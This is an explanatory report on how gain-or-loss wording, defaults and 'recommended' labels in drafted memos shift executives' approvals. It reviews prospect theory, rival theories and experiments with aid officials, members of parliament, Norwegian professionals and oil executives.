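# Framing, defaults and "recommended" labels as influences on executive approval

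## How the wording of a memo can change what gets approved

Framing, defaults and "recommended" labels can change which option a reader chooses even when the options themselves stay the same. The drafter of a memo can describe an outcome as money kept or money lost, arrange for one plan to go ahead if nobody responds, or mark one plan as recommended. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects for more than forty years, mostly with students and members of the public. Fewer have tested people who make decisions for a living, such as managers, officials and financial analysts. For companies, those tests matter most, because executives rarely write the documents they base decisions on.

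### The approval step

At the approval step, an executive or board accepts, changes or rejects a drafted proposal. By then, a drafter (a chief of staff, a finance team, a consultant or, increasingly, an AI system) has looked into the problem, discarded most of the possible responses and written up the two or three that remain, with their costs and chances of success. The executive receives a few pages, one item in a full day, and may have ten minutes for them. The executive has full authority to decide, but the drafter has already chosen the options and their wording, and ten minutes is not enough time to redo the analysis.

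Drafters probably influence a decision most by choosing which options to list, since an executive can't approve a plan that isn't in the memo. But leaving out a good plan withholds a fact, and a well-informed executive may notice the gap. Wording, defaults and labels can change a decision even when the executive has every relevant option and number, and an assistant who checked the memo line by line would find nothing to correct.

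Nobody has yet measured well how often an AI system drafts the memo. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical week, 28 percent of them used no AI, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for longer. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker found that 51 percent of US leaders used AI frequently, meaning a few times a week or more, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17 percent in 2023. These figures cover use for any purpose, and they leave out memos that staff write with AI and send up to executives. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Conference Board study of 775 leaders, which found that leaders now have to review more AI-generated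 work. In the same study, 37 percent said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

### One memo in four versions

Suppose a new competitor threatens $60 million of a firm's annual profit, and the drafter has found two responses. Plan A keeps $20 million for certain. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of keeping all $60 million and a two-in-three chance of keeping none. The drafter could present these plans to the executive in any of the following ways.

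| Version | What the executive reads |
|---|---|
| Gain wording | Plan A keeps $20 million. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of keeping all $60 million and a two-in-three chance of keeping none. |
| Loss wording | Plan A loses $40 million. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of losing nothing and a two-in-three chance of losing all $60 million. |
| Default | The gain-worded text, followed by "Plan A proceeds unless you object." |
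| Recommended label | The gain-worded text, with the first plan headed "Plan A (recommended)". |

On average the plans are worth the same. Plan B's expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 1/3 × $60 million + 2/3 × $0 = $20 million, which is the amount Plan A keeps for certain. In the loss wording, Plan A loses $40 million and Plan B loses an average of 2/3 × $60 million = $40 million. The plans differ only in risk. A cautious executive has good reason to take Plan A, but an executive whose firm will breach its loan terms unless it keeps at least $50 million has good reason to take Plan B, since Plan A would certainly lead to a breach. Neither choice is a mistake in itself. But it is hard to defend approving Plan A after reading the gain wording if one would have approved Plan B after reading the loss wording, because keeping $20 million of $60 million is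 the same outcome as losing $40 million of it.

The example follows the best-known problem in this literature. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the certain program and 28 percent the gamble. When other respondents read the same programs described in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman explained this pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and losses. The competitor memo divides the 600 by ten and replaces lives with millions of dollars. This change of subject has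 some support, since Tversky and Kahneman (1981) also reported reversals in choices about both hypothetical and real money.

Tversky and Kahneman note in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the modern theory of decisions under risk came from a logical analysis of games of chance, and that its founders meant it to model an idealized decision-maker rather than describe real people. An idealized decision-maker would see that a plan that "loses $40 million" of $60 million also "keeps $20 million," and would make the same choice under either wording. Experiments can test how closely a finance director or a board matches this ideal.

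### What the features leave unchanged

Gain and loss wording are two frames, meaning two descriptions of the same facts. They differ in the reference point, the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. For "keeps $20 million", the reference point is the profit left if the competitor takes everything, while for "loses $40 million" it is today's profit. Both reference points are legitimate. No third wording is obviously neutral, but a drafter can give both figures.

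A default is the option that takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing. In the other versions of the memo, neither plan starts until the executive answers. If the drafter adds "Plan A proceeds unless you object", Plan A starts without an answer. The default changes what happens if the executive doesn't reply, but not what either plan would earn. Objecting may also require a meeting or a written justification, or lead to a quarrel with the finance director. An executive who lets Plan A through to avoid such trouble may be acting sensibly, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of the default have to make objecting almost no trouble.

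A recommended label marks the option that a document's author advises. Most real memos contain both a label and arguments for the option. If a memo says "Plan A (recommended)" and then gives a page of reasons for Plan A, an executive who approves it may have followed the reasons, the label, or a view formed before opening the memo. To measure the label's effect, an experimenter has to keep the reasons the same and add or remove only the word "recommended".

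New information works differently from any of these. Suppose the drafter learns that the competitor's launch is in trouble and raises Plan B's chance of success from one in three to one in two. Plan B is now worth $30 million on average, and an executive who switches to it is responding to a change in its prospects. An argument gives the executive a reason to weigh, for example that the firm must refinance its debt in March and cannot afford a bad year. A lie puts a false figure in the memo, such as a one-in-five chance for Plan B. A fact-checker can catch the lie, and a skeptical colleague can dispute the argument, but "keeps $20 million" contains no false figure to catch and no argument to dispute.

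Framing, defaults and "recommended" labels can themselves convey some information. A drafter may write about what the firm will lose because the situation looks bad from close up, and an executive may pick up on that. People can also take a default as quiet advice, assuming somebody chose it for a reason. A label is openly evidence, since it conveys the opinion of a person or system that may have spent three weeks on a question to which the executive will give ten minutes. Deferring to it can be the right thing to do. So if merely changing "keeps" to "loses" reverses a choice, the case for calling that an error is fairly strong, but if a label changes the choice, whether it is an error depends on whether the drafter deserved the trust.

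A single memo can use gain wording, make Plan A the default and label it as recommended. If the executive then approves Plan A, no one can tell from the approval which feature contributed, or whether any did. Researchers separate the effects by varying one feature at a time or by testing every combination. With two wordings, a default present or absent, and a label present or absent, testing every combination requires eight versions of the memo.

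### How researchers measure the effects

The simplest measure of the wording's effect is the percentage-point shift in approval. In an invented example, researchers give the gain-worded memo to 100 executives and the loss-worded memo to another 100, and 65 executives approve Plan A in the gain group and 45 in the loss group. The shift is 20 percentage points, which is a 44 percent increase relative to the loss group. Press reports sometimes use the larger figure. If the executives were assigned to the memos at random, the shift means that at least 20 in every 100 would decide differently depending on the wording. The true number could be higher, because some people may move in the opposite direction and cancel others out.

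Sample size matters here because executives are hard to recruit. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on that shift is about 14 points either way. With 20 in each group, it is about 30 points, and the same percentages would be compatible with no effect. A small study of senior managers that finds "no significant framing effect" may therefore have been unable to detect a large one.

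When participants answer on a scale instead of choosing, researchers usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation). Suppose executives rate their willingness to approve Plan A from 1 to 10. The gain group averages 6.5, the loss group averages 5.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. Then d = (6.5 − 5.5) / 2 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of the gain wording is more favorable to Plan A than about 69 percent of those who read the loss wording. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

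Analysts who pool many experiments often convert yes-or-no choices into d as well, so that they can put all the results on one scale. By the usual conversion, the move from 45 to 65 percent in the invented example, which changes one decision in five, gives a d of about 0.45. Where 90 percent of executives would approve a plan anyway, the same d raises approval only to about 95 percent, which changes about one decision in twenty. A d alone therefore doesn't show how many approvals would change.

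The effect of a "recommended" label is the difference between the approval rate with the label and the rate without it. If 80 percent of executives approve Plan A with the label and 70 percent would have approved it without the label, the effect is 10 percentage points. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the responsible person rejects or changes, is 20 percent in this case, but that figure alone does not distinguish executives who deferred to the label from those who agreed with the plan. For numerical judgments such as forecasts, researchers use the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

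Experimenters also have to decide how many versions of the problem each person sees. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version, and the experimenter compares randomly formed groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees every version, perhaps separated by other tasks, and the experimenter looks for people who contradict themselves. The within-subjects design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. It also shows which individuals changed their answers, while a between-subjects design shows only a difference between groups. Its weakness is that people can notice that the versions are equivalent. Someone who has just read that Plan A keeps $20 million of the $60 million, and then reads that it loses $40 million, may well do the subtraction and deliberately answer consistently. That makes the effect look smaller than it would be for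 a reader who saw only one version.

An executive normally sees only one version of a memo, in which the drafter has chosen to write "keeps" or "loses". Experiments that show each participant one wording (between-subjects) are therefore a closer guide to practice than those that show both (within-subjects), and should usually get more weight when the two disagree. Even so, most experiments make participants choose Plan A or Plan B, whereas an executive can reject both, ask for a Plan C or ask the drafter what happens to the rest of the money. Boards differ again because several people read the same memo before discussing it. If one director points out that keeping $20 million of $60 million means losing $40 million, the whole board has been given both wordings.

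## Why gain and loss wording changes risky choices

In the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 72 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose the certain program when they read about lives saved. A second group of 155 people read that 400 people would die under the certain program, and only 22 percent of them chose it, so the wording shifted the choice by 50 percentage points. The respondents were students answering a short questionnaire in class, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

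Researchers use the term "risky-choice framing" for describing a choice between a sure option and a risky one in terms of either gains or losses. People tend to take the sure option when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses.

### Prospect theory and the $60 million memo

In prospect theory, each further dollar matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The step from gaining $10 to gaining $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. On a graph, the value function is an S-shaped curve that flattens out in both directions from the reference point and is steeper on the loss side.

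Tversky and Kahneman estimated this curve in 1992. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports their median estimates: a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The table applies the curve to the competitor memo, in millions of dollars. It uses the stated probabilities without weighting them and leaves out the 2.25 for now.

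| Wording | Plan A (sure) | Plan B (gamble) | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0 | 1/3 × 60^0.88 ≈ 12.2 | Plan A |
| Loss | −(40^0.88) ≈ −25.7 | −2/3 × 60^0.88 ≈ −24.5 | Plan B |

Under the gain wording, the first $20 million is worth 14.0 and the remaining $40 million adds only 22.7, although it is twice as much money, so risking the first $20 million for a chance at the rest looks like a poor trade. Under the loss wording, the first $40 million of losses reduces value by 25.7 and the last $20 million by only another 11.0. To a reader who expects to lose $40 million anyway, losing another $20 million matters comparatively little, and a one-in-three chance of losing nothing looks attractive.

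Diminishing sensitivity alone produces this flip. Loss aversion, which people often credit for framing effects, plays no part in it. Every outcome in the loss wording is either a loss or zero, so the loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both scores, giving about −57.8 for Plan A and −55.1 for Plan B. Plan B still scores better, and the ratio between the scores is the same as it would be with any other multiplier. Loss aversion would matter for a plan that could leave the firm either above or below its reference point, such as an acquisition that might raise or reduce profit.

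The formula also implies that wording matters mainly when the two plans are close in merit. Under the gain wording, Plan B is worth as much as a certain $17.2 million. Under the loss wording, it is as bad as a certain loss of $37.8 million, which would leave $22.2 million. If Plan A kept $19 million or $21 million instead of $20 million, the preference would still flip with the wording. If it kept $25 million, a reader with these values would approve it under either wording.

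According to prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve. This strengthens both preferences, because Plan B's possible gain counts for less under the gain wording and its possible loss counts for less under the loss wording.

These attitudes to risk can cost money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, yet only 3 percent chose it. When another 86 people saw the pairs already combined,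 all of them picked the better one. An executive who approves a safe proposal on Monday and a risky rescue on Thursday considers the two choices separately, as the 150 people did.

### Attribute and goal framing

Much of the wording in a business memo describes a single figure rather than a gamble. In attribute framing, a writer describes one property in positive or negative terms, such as saying that a service "retained 90 percent of its customers" or "lost 10 percent". Prospect theory's account of risk doesn't apply here, because neither description involves risk. Most researchers think instead that positive words call up positive associations. Kühberger judges that the evidence mostly supports attribute framing but is thinner than the evidence for framing in risky choices. One meta-analysis of 25 studies on food found that gain wording had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost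 none on intentions (d = 0.05). Positive wording might therefore improve an executive's opinion of the service without leading to a bigger budget.

Goal framing means arguing for an action by citing either the benefits of taking it ("if we replace the servers, we avoid outages") or the losses from not taking it ("if we don't replace the servers, we will have outages"). The evidence that this choice of wording matters is weak, and meta-analyses mostly find very small effects, with d around 0.10 for persuasiveness.

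Attribute and risky-choice framing may be less distinct than these definitions suggest. In 2013, Kühberger and Gradl asked people to rate each option alone instead of choosing between two. The wording changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. "Keeps $20 million" may therefore work much as "retained 90 percent" does, by making one option sound good.

### Rival explanations

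Several explanations start from what the sentences mention rather than from a value curve. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd proposed in 1991, holds that people choose using the simplest gist that separates the options, without using the exact amounts. Under the gain wording, Plan A becomes "some money kept" and Plan B becomes "some money kept, or none". People choose Plan A because keeping some money is better than keeping none. Under the loss wording, Plan A becomes "some money lost" and Plan B becomes "some money lost, or none". People then choose Plan B because losing none is better than losing some.

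Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make different predictions about what happens when a drafter deletes a clause. Suppose the gain-worded memo gives Plan B's one-in-three chance of keeping everything but omits the chance of keeping none. In prospect theory, the deletion should change nothing because an outcome of zero has a value of zero. In fuzzy-trace theory, the framing effect should vanish because the word "none" was the reason to prefer Plan A. Kühberger and Tanner tested this on 558 people in 2010. When the gamble was described in full, 30 percent chose it under gain wording and 61 percent under loss wording. Without the zero outcome, the figures were 52 and 48 percent. With only the zero outcome, they were 23 and 78 percent. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the main findings with 1,119 Chinese participants. These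 results are a serious problem for prospect theory, at least as people usually apply it.

Another explanation is that the sure option is incompletely described. "Plan A keeps $20 million" doesn't state what happens to the other $40 million, so a reader could take it to mean "at least $20 million". Plan A would then be better than Plan B on average. A reader who takes "loses $40 million" to mean "at least $40 million" would have good reason to avoid Plan A. Someone who reads the memos this way can choose differently in each without being inconsistent, because the memos seem to describe different prospects. Consistent with this, the framing effect disappeared when Druckman (2001) described the sure program by both the 200 people saved and the 400 who would die.

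Sher and McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice of frame carries information. People tend to describe things by a property that is higher than they expected, so a glass that somebody calls half full was probably empty before. By the same logic, a drafter who writes "keeps $20 million" may have feared that the firm would keep less. Kühberger concludes from such work that framing effects reflect successful communication and do not prove irrationality. In a company, this defense depends on whether drafters choose wording that reflects their expectations. If a finance director wrote "loses" to get a plan approved, the inference misleads, and the memo looks identical to one written out of real worry. The argument also does not explain why Tversky and Kahneman's respondents gave up $10, since nobody there had two ways of describing one outcome.

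Some evidence for reference points also comes from experiments without language. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes one in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained 14 starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the birds' preferences shifted much as people's do. Other researchers dispute whether the birds were treating outcomes as gains and losses. If they were, wording alone cannot fully explain such shifts, and in companies too, something other than a memo's wording, such as a profit target, could set the reference point.

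### What remains when the descriptions are complete

In the original disease problem, the sure option mentions only the people saved in one version and only the deaths in the other, so the versions differ in what they mention as well as in their wording. To separate these effects, DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, had the sure option and the gamble each mention the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. This gave nine pairs of descriptions in gain wording and nine in loss wording. Among 906 online participants and 521 students, what the descriptions mentioned explained much, but not all, of the variation in choices. Wording still seemed to affect choices when both options mentioned both outcomes, but only 97 people took this part of the test, and most earlier studies had found no such effect.

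In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. They resembled the national population on most measures but were better educated. This time 477 people saw complete descriptions. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and a $15,000 investment. The table shows how often they chose the gamble.

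| What the descriptions mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version: one side of the sure option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 |
| Bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20.3 |

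Complete descriptions cut the effect by more than half, but it remained statistically significant overall and in three of the four scenarios. Incomplete descriptions therefore explain only part of the effect.

The lower rows matter at least as much to anyone who reads memos. Within the gain wording, the share choosing the gamble ran from 11.3 to 62.0 percent depending on which sides the text mentioned. In the competitor memo, the 11.3 percent version would read "Plan A keeps $20 million. Plan B has a two-in-three chance of keeping nothing." Both sentences are true, and a reader who knows that $60 million is at stake can work out what they omit. Even so, mentioning only some sides moved choices about twice as far as the standard change from gain to loss wording.

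DeKay suggests that some effect remains because the complete descriptions still used the vocabulary of their frame. In the gain version 400 people "will not be saved", whereas in the loss version they die. Readers may find "will not be saved" milder than the gamble's flat statement that nobody will be saved. Of the models DeKay tested, only the one that adjusted for this accounted for the remaining effect, and it also fitted the 2024 data. But DeKay did not preregister the model, and it needs to be tested on new data. This account would help explain why Druckman's mixed description, in which some people are saved and others die, removed the effect entirely.

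### How large the effect is in the general population

The original experiment overstated the effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the disease problem to about 6,270 people in 36 samples for the Many Labs project, and reported the results in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They found an effect of d = 0.60 (99 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples. Its size varied across samples no more than chance would produce, and did not depend on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or in the United States or elsewhere.

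A 1999 meta-analysis that Kühberger summarizes found that 63 percent of people chose the sure option when outcomes were worded as gains and 41 percent when they were worded as losses, a gap of 22 points. A 2022 study that varied the numbers, topics and layout found an average gap of about 26 points. Among ordinary adults, then, the standard wording changes about one choice in four or five. This effect is about half the size Tversky and Kahneman first reported, but it is still large enough to decide a close vote.

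A shift of this size doesn't always reverse the majority. In DeKay's standard version, most people took the sure option even under loss wording. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) reports a similar result for another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which 84 percent avoided risk with gains and 56 percent still did with losses. The calculation for the $60 million memo predicts that everyone will switch because it assumes every reader has the same curve. In real groups, some members prefer Plan A however the drafter describes it.

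The effect does not always appear. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) tested a COVID version on 1,000 Americans in fall 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic found effects at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, so the seriousness of the subject is unlikely to be the reason. One difference is that Gaines's gain wording referred to saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes the remaining 400 easier to notice. The format of the numbers matters in other experiments too. Mueller Trede (2018) reports that gain and loss wording has less influence when people read outcomes as proportions instead of absolute amounts, and argues that this challenges the idea of a single fixed value curve.

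The framing effect also depends on the odds. In *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, DeKay and Garge (2023) tested 807 people and pooled the results with earlier data, for a total of 2,518. The effect was largest at moderate probabilities and smaller, though still sizeable, near 1 or 99 percent. None of the five theories they compared explained all the results, but prospect theory did slightly better than fuzzy-trace theory, the reverse of what happens when experimenters delete clauses. The value curve alone predicts some of the drop in the effect at extreme probabilities. If Plan B has a one-in-three chance of success, the curve predicts that the wording will change the choice whenever Plan A keeps between $17.2 million and $22.2 million, a range of about $5 million. With a 95 percent chance, the range runs only from $56.6 million to $58.0 million.

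## Gain-loss framing tested on managers, executives and officials

Among ordinary adults, the standard change from gain to loss wording alters about one in four or five choices. Experiments on people who evaluate proposals for a living have found effects of widely varying size, but little evidence that the job itself makes them harder to sway, even though they have read many proposals and know that drafters choose their words.

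### Aid officials who saw one version

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed random samples of professional staff by email at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. In all, 2,878 people answered at least part of the survey, with response rates of 43 percent at the World Bank and 72 percent at DfID. Many of them prepare policy for others to approve, so their work is closer to the memo drafter's than to the executive's.

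The survey, which overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic, used a version of the disease problem as its framing question. The question kept the original odds, but the disease was expected to infect 12,000 people. In the gain version, the safe treatment would save 4,000 of them. In the loss version, 8,000 would die with that treatment. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random, and picked the treatment the health authorities should use.

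Of the 1,314 people who read the gain version, 22 percent chose the risky treatment, compared with 65 percent of the 1,277 who read the loss version. The gap of 43 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3 points and is not far below the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found among students. The World Bank's 2018 summary, *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases*, describes loss readers as "45% more likely" to take the risk, but that figure is a difference of 45 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share choosing the risky treatment was almost three times as large among loss readers as among gain readers.

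Adjusting for age, gender, employer, salary grade, economics training and work on health did not shrink the gap. Senior staff and health specialists took the risky option about as often as others overall, but this doesn't show whether the wording swayed them equally. Testing that would require comparing the gap between groups, such as senior and junior staff.

The two versions also gave different information. Gain readers were not told that infected people die without treatment, so they could assume that many of the other 8,000 would recover. Banuri and colleagues argue that this ambiguity should have made the gamble more attractive to gain readers and so narrowed the gap. But it could also have widened the gap, because readers who thought the others might well recover would have had less reason to gamble on saving them. As in most such experiments, the sure option also mentioned only one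 side of the outcome. DeKay's results with US adults suggest that giving both sides would have reduced the effect considerably.

### Discussion in pairs

Organizations often rely on discussion to catch errors of judgment, and Banuri and colleagues tested this at an annual retreat for DfID economists. In the morning, 81 of them answered one version of the problem alone. In the afternoon, they formed 39 pairs, discussed the same version and answered again. In the morning answers, economists who read the loss version chose the risky treatment more often than those who read the gain version, by 17 percentage points. After discussion the gap was slightly larger, but the increase was not significant.

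Discussion did help with other tasks in the same session. The economists' accuracy in reading a table of results from a minimum-wage study rose by 12 percent after they talked. According to the World Bank summary, discussion also eliminated the tendency to keep funding a project because of money already spent. Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps when a problem has a right answer that people recognize once somebody says it. The table task has such an answer, but in the disease problem either treatment is defensible, and the inconsistency appears only when one compares people who read different versions. Both members of each pair had read the same version, so neither brought the other wording to the conversation, and the same is true of directors who have all read the same memo.

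However, the experiment at the retreat was too small to detect whether discussion had halved or doubled the effect. With about 40 people reading each version, the margin of error on the first gap is roughly 20 points. With about 20 pairs, the margin is roughly 30 points.

### Members of parliament compared with citizens

Politicians are closer to executives because they approve proposals rather than draft them. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to representative samples of citizens in each country. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. An estimated 41 percent of politicians chose the risky program under gain wording, compared with 80 percent under loss wording. Among citizens,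 the estimated share rose from 36 to 71 percent.

The gap was 39 points among politicians and 35 among citizens, but the politicians' figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is unclear which group's gap was larger. The effect was large among politicians in Belgium (41 to 83 percent) and Canada (34 to 79 percent). It was smaller in Israel (53 to 69 percent), but only 29 Israeli members took part. Because the politicians were older on average and more often male than the public, Sheffer and colleagues repeated the comparison with citizens of similar age and gender, and the framing result changed little. Stressing accountability did not clearly change how many politicians took the risk.

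Comparing politicians with citizens is more informative than comparing aid officials with the students of 1981, because the politicians and citizens answered the same problem at about the same time. The comparison doesn't support the idea that people who reach high office resist the influence of wording. A large effect among professionals also shouldn't be read as a special weakness, since this version of the problem shifted ordinary citizens' answers by 35 points too, well above the average effect in the wider literature.

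In a second round of interviews, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans. One offered 3 percent growth with a 3 percent budget deficit, and the other offered 5 percent growth with a 5 percent deficit. Sheffer and colleagues varied which plan they presented as the status quo. Overall, 67 percent of politicians and 64 percent of citizens chose the status quo plan.

The status quo mattered more than those totals show. Politicians chose the 3 percent plan 69 percent of the time when it was the existing policy and 34 percent of the time when it was the alternative, a difference of 35 points. For citizens the figures were 68 and 40 percent, a difference of 28 points, so politicians were at least as attached to the existing policy as citizens were. Politicians' views on government intervention in the economy did not explain the pattern. Some of this attachment may be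 sensible, because changing an economic policy usually has costs.

### Norwegian leaders who saw both versions

*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals and registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance. The first three experiments used decisions from the participants' own line of work. Each person read both the gain and the loss version, in random order. After each version, they chose a plan and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky plan), with 5 meaning no preference.

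| Participants | Number | Decision | Average rating, gain wording | Average rating, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Staff of a municipality, mostly leaders | 237 | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Staff of a hospital, mostly leaders | 239 | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Employees and leaders from many organizations | 590 | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

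Loss wording moved preferences toward risk in every group, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the nine-point scale, and each shift was statistically significant. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the shifts were small by Cohen's convention, with a Cohen's d between 0.15 and 0.18. All the averages stayed below 5, so the typical participant leaned toward the safe plan under either wording.

Mayiwar also reports Bayes factors, which measure how many times likelier the data are if the wording matters than if it doesn't. A value of 1 favors neither side. The four values are 0.43, 0.68, 0.72 and 1.74, which would make the evidence inconclusive at best. They seem inconsistent with the significance tests, especially in the largest group, where chance would produce such a shift less than once in a thousand times. The discrepancy seems to come from the calculation. The published values match those obtained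 by treating the gain and loss ratings as coming from different people, which loses the precision gained by asking everyone twice. With the ratings paired, the same method gives Bayes factors of roughly 1, 4, 9 and 10,000. The effect on these professionals was slight, but in the largest group it is hardly in doubt.

These experiments mainly tested whether people decide differently for others than for themselves. This matters in a company, where an executive mostly risks other people's money and jobs. The framing effect was about the same in participants who decided for themselves and in those who decided for a client or colleague. The samples were large enough to detect a framing effect that reversed when people decided for others, but they could have missed one that only weakened.

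Executives may also have little incentive to resist framing effects. Mayiwar cites experiments by Dorison and Heller (2022) in which observers trusted decision-makers more, and thought them better leaders, when their choices responded to gain and loss framing. A chief executive who treats "keeps $20 million" and "loses $40 million" as the same outcome may seem cold to staff.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

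The effect converts to a Cohen's d of about 1.0 for both the aid officials and the members of parliament, but less than 0.2 for the Norwegians. The Many Labs estimate for the general population is 0.60. The experiments differ in several ways more obvious than nationality, and national character is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Much of it is probably due to participants seeing both versions, since they could notice the match and repeat their earlier answer. In the Norwegian data, people's two ratings were positively correlated in every group, with a correlation of 0.74 in the largest. Stable attitudes to risk would also produce such a correlation, so it doesn't prove that people were trying to be consistent. Mayiwar found that controlling for the order of the versions did not change the results. A better test would use only each person's first answer, given before they saw the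 other version.

The use of ratings can explain only part of the difference. Many people can cross from one side of a scale to the other while the average moves very little. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations carries at most about 7 percent of people across any given point on the scale, far short of 43 percent. The Norwegians also made a direct choice before each rating, and analyzing those choices gave similar results.

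The decisions also differed. Aid officials and politicians chose for thousands of strangers facing a deadly disease, whereas the Norwegians considered pensions, layoffs and pay. Participants in the last experiment also faced a milder gamble, with a lower chance of the worst outcome. Subject matter may well affect the size of the effect, but Kühberger reports that in meta-analyses most changes to the task and design did not alter it dramatically. A change of topic alone is therefore unlikely to reduce an effect from 1.0 to 0.2. The ambiguity in the Ebola question may also have contributed to the difference, though it is unclear whether it raised or lowered the effect.

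An experiment that randomly showed similar managers either one version or both would show how much the design matters. Until someone runs one, the results from officials and politicians are the better guide to how people respond to a memo with one wording, while the Norwegian results are more relevant to a memo that gives both.

### Oil executives and a $60 million venture

Unlike these studies, *Risk Taking Over Gains and Losses* (Wehrung, 1989) specifically recruited corporate executives. Its 113 participants came from 29 oil and gas firms based in Houston and Calgary. Wehrung asked each firm for people at vice-president level or above with authority over exploration, production or finance. Participants averaged fifteen years of managerial experience in the industry.

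Each executive considered a drilling venture in which the firm had already invested $60 million. The firm could keep its share and accept an uncertain result, or sell the share to a partner for a fixed amount. For each situation, the executive recommended keeping or selling, then named the lowest price the firm should accept. Wehrung classified the executives by comparing this price with the venture's expected value. If the venture had a 25 percent chance of a $60 million net gain and would otherwise break even, its expected value would be $15 million. An executive who would not sell for less than $20 million would be taking a risk that the average return doesn't justify, while one who would sell for $10 million would be accepting less than the expected value to avoid risk.

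| Prospects of the venture (otherwise it breaks even) | Risk-taking | Neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of gaining $60 million | 38.9% | 34.5% | 26.5% |
| 75% chance of gaining $60 million | 23.9% | 43.4% | 32.7% |
| 25% chance of losing $60 million | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.8% |
| 75% chance of losing $60 million | 54.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

When facing losses, far more executives took risks than avoided them, as prospect theory predicts. When the venture had a 75 percent chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $45 million, the executives would on average accept a sure loss of at most about $35 million to get out of it. When facing gains, about as many executives took risks as avoided them across the two situations, although prospect theory predicts caution.

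The full reversal, in which the same person is cautious over gains and takes risks over losses, was uncommon. With a 75 percent chance of the gain or loss, 23.0 percent of the executives showed it and 2.7 percent showed the opposite pattern. With a 25 percent chance, the figures were nearly equal, at 12.4 and 10.6 percent. Between a third and a half of the executives priced each of these ventures at exactly its expected value. Just over half gave answers fully consistent with expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk.

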